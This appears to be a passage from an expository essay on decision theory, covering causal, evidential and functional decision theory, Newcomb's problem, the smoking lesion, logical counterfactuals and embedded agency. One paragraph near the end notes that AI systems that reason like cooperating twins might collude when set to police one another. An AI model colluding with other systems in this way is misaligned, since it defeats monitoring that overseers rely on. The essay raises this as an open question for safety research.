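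where the outer sum is over K, the possible combinations of things the agent can't influence, and the inner sum is over C, the possible states of things she may influence. The contents of the opaque box belong in K, so their probability doesn't depend on the act.

The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who do so almost never leave with a million dollars, while people who take one box nearly always do. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also agree that, before the predictor arrives, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box. In the graph, that would be an intervention on the disposition, but at the moment of choice the agent can intervene only on the act. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes even if the predictor is certain to be right, because someone who takes one box and finds the million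 would have had $1,001,000 by taking both.

Their position is harder to defend when no choice is stable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a case called Death in Damascus, in which Death has perfectly predicted where a man will be tomorrow and will look for him there. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost equivalent to $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. If he expects to stay, he thinks Death will be in Damascus, so with Death's location held fixed he would do better to flee. But once he expects to flee, the same reasoning favors staying.

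The philosopher James Joyce proposes that the man settle on probabilities at which both options look equally good, here a 50.05% probability of staying. But the man then evaluates his options as if he had about an even chance of surviving, although he knows that he will die wherever he goes. Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict. The coin would give him a real 50% chance of survival, but he turns it down because, by his own calculation, it adds nothing. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the paper for a philosophy journal, replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal decision theorists would not accept that their theory goes wrong in well-known examples of this sort.

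### Good news and the smoking lesion

Evidential decision theorists condition on the act and choose the one that would be the best news. They take one box, and they can point out that people who do so have ended up richer. Their calculation also requires less information. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that one can estimate the expected outcome given an act by watching similar agents face the same problem. Estimating the effect of the act itself requires a randomised trial that assigns acts in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

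The smoking lesion is the hard case for evidential decision theory. In this thought experiment, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. If we replace the disposition with the lesion and the prediction with the cancer, the network and the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Conditioning on the act gives an expected value of $990,000 for not smoking and $11,000 for smoking, so the agent gives up smoking even though this does nothing to prevent cancer.

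The usual reply is Ellery Eells's tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the agent can notice whether she has the craving. Once she takes it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion. Similarly, the gardener who records the ache in his knee can safely compare days on which it felt the same. But Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem and concluded that one should take both boxes. An evidential decision theorist who adopts this defence can therefore no longer support the theory by arguing that people who take one box get rich.

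The example is also contrived, because the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires. If everyone reasoned evidentially, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares accept these points and recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They prefer one in which self-knowledge doesn't help.

In their example, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer finds out whether the rumour is true and perfectly predicts what the homeowner would do on receiving a letter that demands $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

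- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

The letter is a collider, since it depends on both the termites and the prediction. Once the homeowner has received it, paying becomes evidence that she has no termites. An evidential reasoner conditions on the letter and the act together, so she pays, even though paying has no effect on termites. If one house in ten has termites, homeowners who would pay lose $100,900 on average, compared with $100,000 for those who would refuse. An evidential reasoner who fixed her policy before any letter arrived would refuse, because a policy by itself is not evidence about termites.

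### A causal theorist who takes one box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn long defended taking both boxes but later changed his mind. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012) argues that decision graphs usually leave out the decision itself, the mental state in which beliefs and desires lead to an intention. This state comes before the physical act and can have other effects besides it. Spohn calls a graph that includes decisions as separate nodes a reflexive decision graph.

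He finds the idea easiest to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner detects, by midnight, that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. If you put off the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, so you can't honestly intend the night before to do it. If you decide before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. You would accept a few hours of illness for $10,000, so you decide to drink, and at noon you do so without reconsidering.

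Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the agent's decision as the common cause of the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box then makes a full box likely by ordinary causation, so a causal decision theorist should decide to take one box. In the smoking lesion the decision doesn't cause the cancer, so he still advises smoking. He would advise against it if the desire to smoke caused cancer independently of smoking itself.

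If we remove the decision from a reflexive graph, the act and the prediction are still correlated, and the smaller graph needs an arrow to represent this. Spohn's general rule is to draw such an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one. Here it would run from the prediction to the act, and intervening on the act would delete it. He therefore makes an exception and draws a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction, so called because it stands for the missing common cause and not for an effect on the past. He makes this exception because he thinks a side effect of a decision should count equally whether it happens before or after the act.

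The argument depends on when the agent decides. In the usual story, she first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people already believe that no polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. If she decides only after the predictor has left, her decision has no effect on the prediction, and the causal calculation again favours taking both boxes.

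### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to recommend both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent asks which output of this function would have the best results. In the graph, she intervenes on the node for the output, which changes her act and everything else that depends on that output.

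Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 because they compute the same sum. A good predictor likewise works out what the agent's function will return, so the function's output has an arrow to the prediction as well as to the act. Intervening on the output gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two. Cancer does not involve computing the agent's function, so the output has no arrow to cancer, and the agent smokes.

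Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that causal decision theorists can accept, which is whether an agent would bind herself to a choice in advance if she could. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor made a prediction, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because this would not remove the lesion.

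Functional and causal decision theorists also disagree when the agent faces a copy of herself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist defects, since this gives $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin defects too, so each gets $1,000. Evidential and functional decision theorists cooperate, as do their twins, so each gets $1,000,000.

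MacDermott and colleagues show that this case depends on what it means to intervene on a policy. They imagine two agents with identical source code, which a computer compiles separately for each. If an intervention changes only the compiled version inside one agent, the other agent is unaffected, and the shared source code is a common cause of the two policies. If an intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, the other agent's policy is downstream of the first agent's. They call the first model physical and the second logical. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) describes timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory, in similar terms. The theory adds a node for the shared computation above the decision, then cuts the arrows into that node.

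With mechanism variables, MacDermott and colleagues can write the three theories side by side:

- causal: E[utility | do(act), observations]
- evidential: E[utility | act, observations]
- functional: E[utility | do(policy)], with the policy understood in the logical sense

The last formula doesn't condition on what the agent has observed, a property called updatelessness. This matters when both boxes are transparent and the predictor has put $1 million in the second box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. Causal and evidential decision theorists who see the $1 million take both boxes and get $1,001,000. A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy nearly always find the second box full. MacDermott and colleagues point out that updatelessness alone explains this choice. A causal decision theorist who chose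 a whole policy without conditioning on observations would also take one box, and could justify this by physical causation alone.

The same property makes functional decision theorists refuse blackmail even after it has happened. Suppose someone threatens to cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and makes the threat only if he predicts that she will pay. If he mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs them $900 on average, which is less than paying. Schwarz finds this advice insane, because the agent is already being blackmailed and paying costs her far less than the damage would. Yudkowsky and Soares judge the policy by its average cost to everyone who holds it, including those who are never threatened, while Schwarz considers what happens to someone who has been threatened. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement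 from neutral premises.

### How could a mathematical fact have been different?

Functional decision theory asks what would happen if the agent's function returned a different output, but a mathematical function has only one output for a given input. If the function returns "one box", supposing that it returned "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 were something other than 7336. Questions of this kind are called logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a rule for answering them. Their formula assumes that a graph showing which facts would change with the output is already available, and they call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. They are somewhat encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

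One proposal is to find the arrows between mathematical facts in the way that researchers find causal arrows in data. An agent with limited computing power is uncertain about many mathematical facts, so it can give them a joint probability distribution, look for conditional independences, and draw the graph that fits. But once the agent knows the facts, they all have probability 1 or 0, and no dependence is left to find. It would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance or somehow forget what it knows. Another version avoids this by counting two facts as dependent if a proof of one makes it easier to prove the other.

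Neither version is complete. Independence alone didn't determine the direction of the arrow between the sky and the sprinkler, and there is no obvious way to randomize what a function returns, as one could randomize the sprinkler by tossing a coin each morning. Finite factored sets can order variables that are functions of one another, but they don't provide a way to set one of them either.

Schwarz doubts that the step can be completed, for three reasons:

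- **Anything follows from a contradiction.** When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever they can derive from it. By that standard, if the function had returned "two boxes", the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars, or a round square.
- **The probabilities stop being probabilities.** The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out. Her degrees of belief then break the laws of probability.
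- **It is unclear what else to hold fixed.** If the function had returned something different in this problem, would it also have done so in other problems? If so, an agent might choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act somewhere else.

He also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to give bad advice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to not existing. Following the theory, he therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his position has none and is happier.

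Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They acknowledge that fairness is hard to define precisely. For example, if someone punishes everybody who acts like a copy of a particular agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on acts. Schwarz answers that nobody has an independent definition of fairness that makes their claim true.

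Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box. This is an ordinary possibility and corresponds to intervening on her disposition. It seems to be enough for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has studied the agent, so a different disposition would have caused a different prediction. It is not enough when the agent has a twin whose mind would have stayed the same if hers had been different. Only cases like the twin case require logical counterfactuals, unless one is willing to intervene further back, on a common cause such as the shared source code.

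### No outside from which to intervene

Even without predictors or copies, trouble arises when an agent is part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He acts on it only through the controller, and he can think of the game as a function from button presses to results. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her choice is one more fact about that world, and only one of her possible acts ever happens. The do-operator treats an agent as if it were in Alexei's position, because it sets a variable from outside the model, but Emmy's model has to include Emmy herself.

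If Emmy knows her own program and it is deterministic, she may be able to work out what she will do. Suppose she knows she will turn left. Then the probability that she turns right is 0, and conditioning on turning right means dividing 0 by 0.

Logical reasoning can fail in a stranger way. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it gets whatever it takes. The agent is a program that searches for proofs about how much money each act would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. This looks safe, but given enough time to search, the program takes the $5:

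1. Let P be the sentence "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."
2. Suppose P has a proof. The program finds it and therefore takes the $5.
3. P is then true. The first half is true because taking the $5 does bring $5. The second half is true because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence counts as true when its first part is false.
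4. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any sentence for which one can prove this has a proof. P therefore has a proof, and the program takes the $5.

The program's reasoning is logically valid, but "if" sentences of this kind are a bad way to compare acts. The sentence about the $10 is true only because the program doesn't take the $10.

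Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own act doesn't necessarily help. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that can take either $1 or $100. It nearly always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has disrupted its brain, in which case it also has to pay a $1,000 hospital bill. If it conditions on taking the $100, it expects to lose $900, so it keeps taking the $1.

A better remedy is to make the agent sometimes act at random, as the gardener did with his morning coin toss, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent then learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer couldn't foresee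 a theft that results from a rare random impulse, so it may do the applicant no harm, but he would detect a settled willingness to steal and turn the applicant down.

These problems are easy from outside, where anyone can see that the program should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that we see this because we have already divided the world into an agent and a setting into which we could put a different agent, and making that division is most of the work of solving them. Modellers make the same division whenever they mark the decision in a diagram. This does no harm when the modeller is not the agent and wants to know what the agent can influence, but it leaves open how an agent should draw a diagram that contains itself.

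### Control over predictors and copies

A claim that an agent controls a prediction or a copy needs to specify the variable on which one intervenes.

| Intervention on | Contents of the opaque box | Cancer from the lesion | The twin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | No influence | No influence | No influence |
| The agent's own disposition, before any prediction | Probability of a full box 0.99 or 0.01 | No influence | No influence |
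| The shared computation | Probability of a full box 0.99 or 0.01 | No influence | Complete control |

The second row contains ordinary causal claims. An experimenter could test whether an agent's disposition influences the box by assigning dispositions at random before the predictor studied the agents, then checking which boxes the predictor filled. If the predictor is equally likely to err in either direction, the channel capacity from the disposition to the box is 0.92 bits when she is right 99% of the time and 0.19 bits when she is right 75% of the time. The capacity from the act to the box is zero in both cases.

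No similar experiment can test the claim of complete control in the last row, because nobody can make a fixed function return a different output for the same input. An experimenter can give both twins a new program, but that intervenes on their shared source code, which neither twin can change from her room. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and much less over agents that are only similar. They leave this as a question because nobody knows how such control should decrease as agents become less similar.

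The question matters in practice for AI systems because developers can copy them and other systems can inspect their code. MacDermott and colleagues note that some safety proposals rely on AI systems policing one another, in the hope that each will do best by reporting the others. Systems that reason like the cooperating twins might collude instead. If they do, a diagram that cuts each system's act from its causes would understate what they can achieve together.

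Predicting an agent's choice can also reduce what the agent influences. Suppose the gardener's neighbour has to leave for work before he decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. Instead of watching the sprinkler, she predicts what he will do, correctly 99% of the time. If she expects him to leave the sprinkler off, she waters with her hose, which is equally reliable. He decides without looking at the sky.

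| His usual policy | Wet if he turns the sprinkler on today | Wet if he leaves it off today |
|---|---|---|
| Always water | 0.950 | 0.505 |
| Never water | 0.995 | 0.946 |

If the gardener always waters, leaving the sprinkler off once lowers the probability of wet grass by about 0.45, because the neighbour doesn't expect it. Changing his policy from always watering to never watering lowers it only from 0.950 to 0.946. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. He can't reliably get the larger reduction by planning to surprise her, because the plan becomes part of his disposition, and she will have predicted it on 99 days out of 100.
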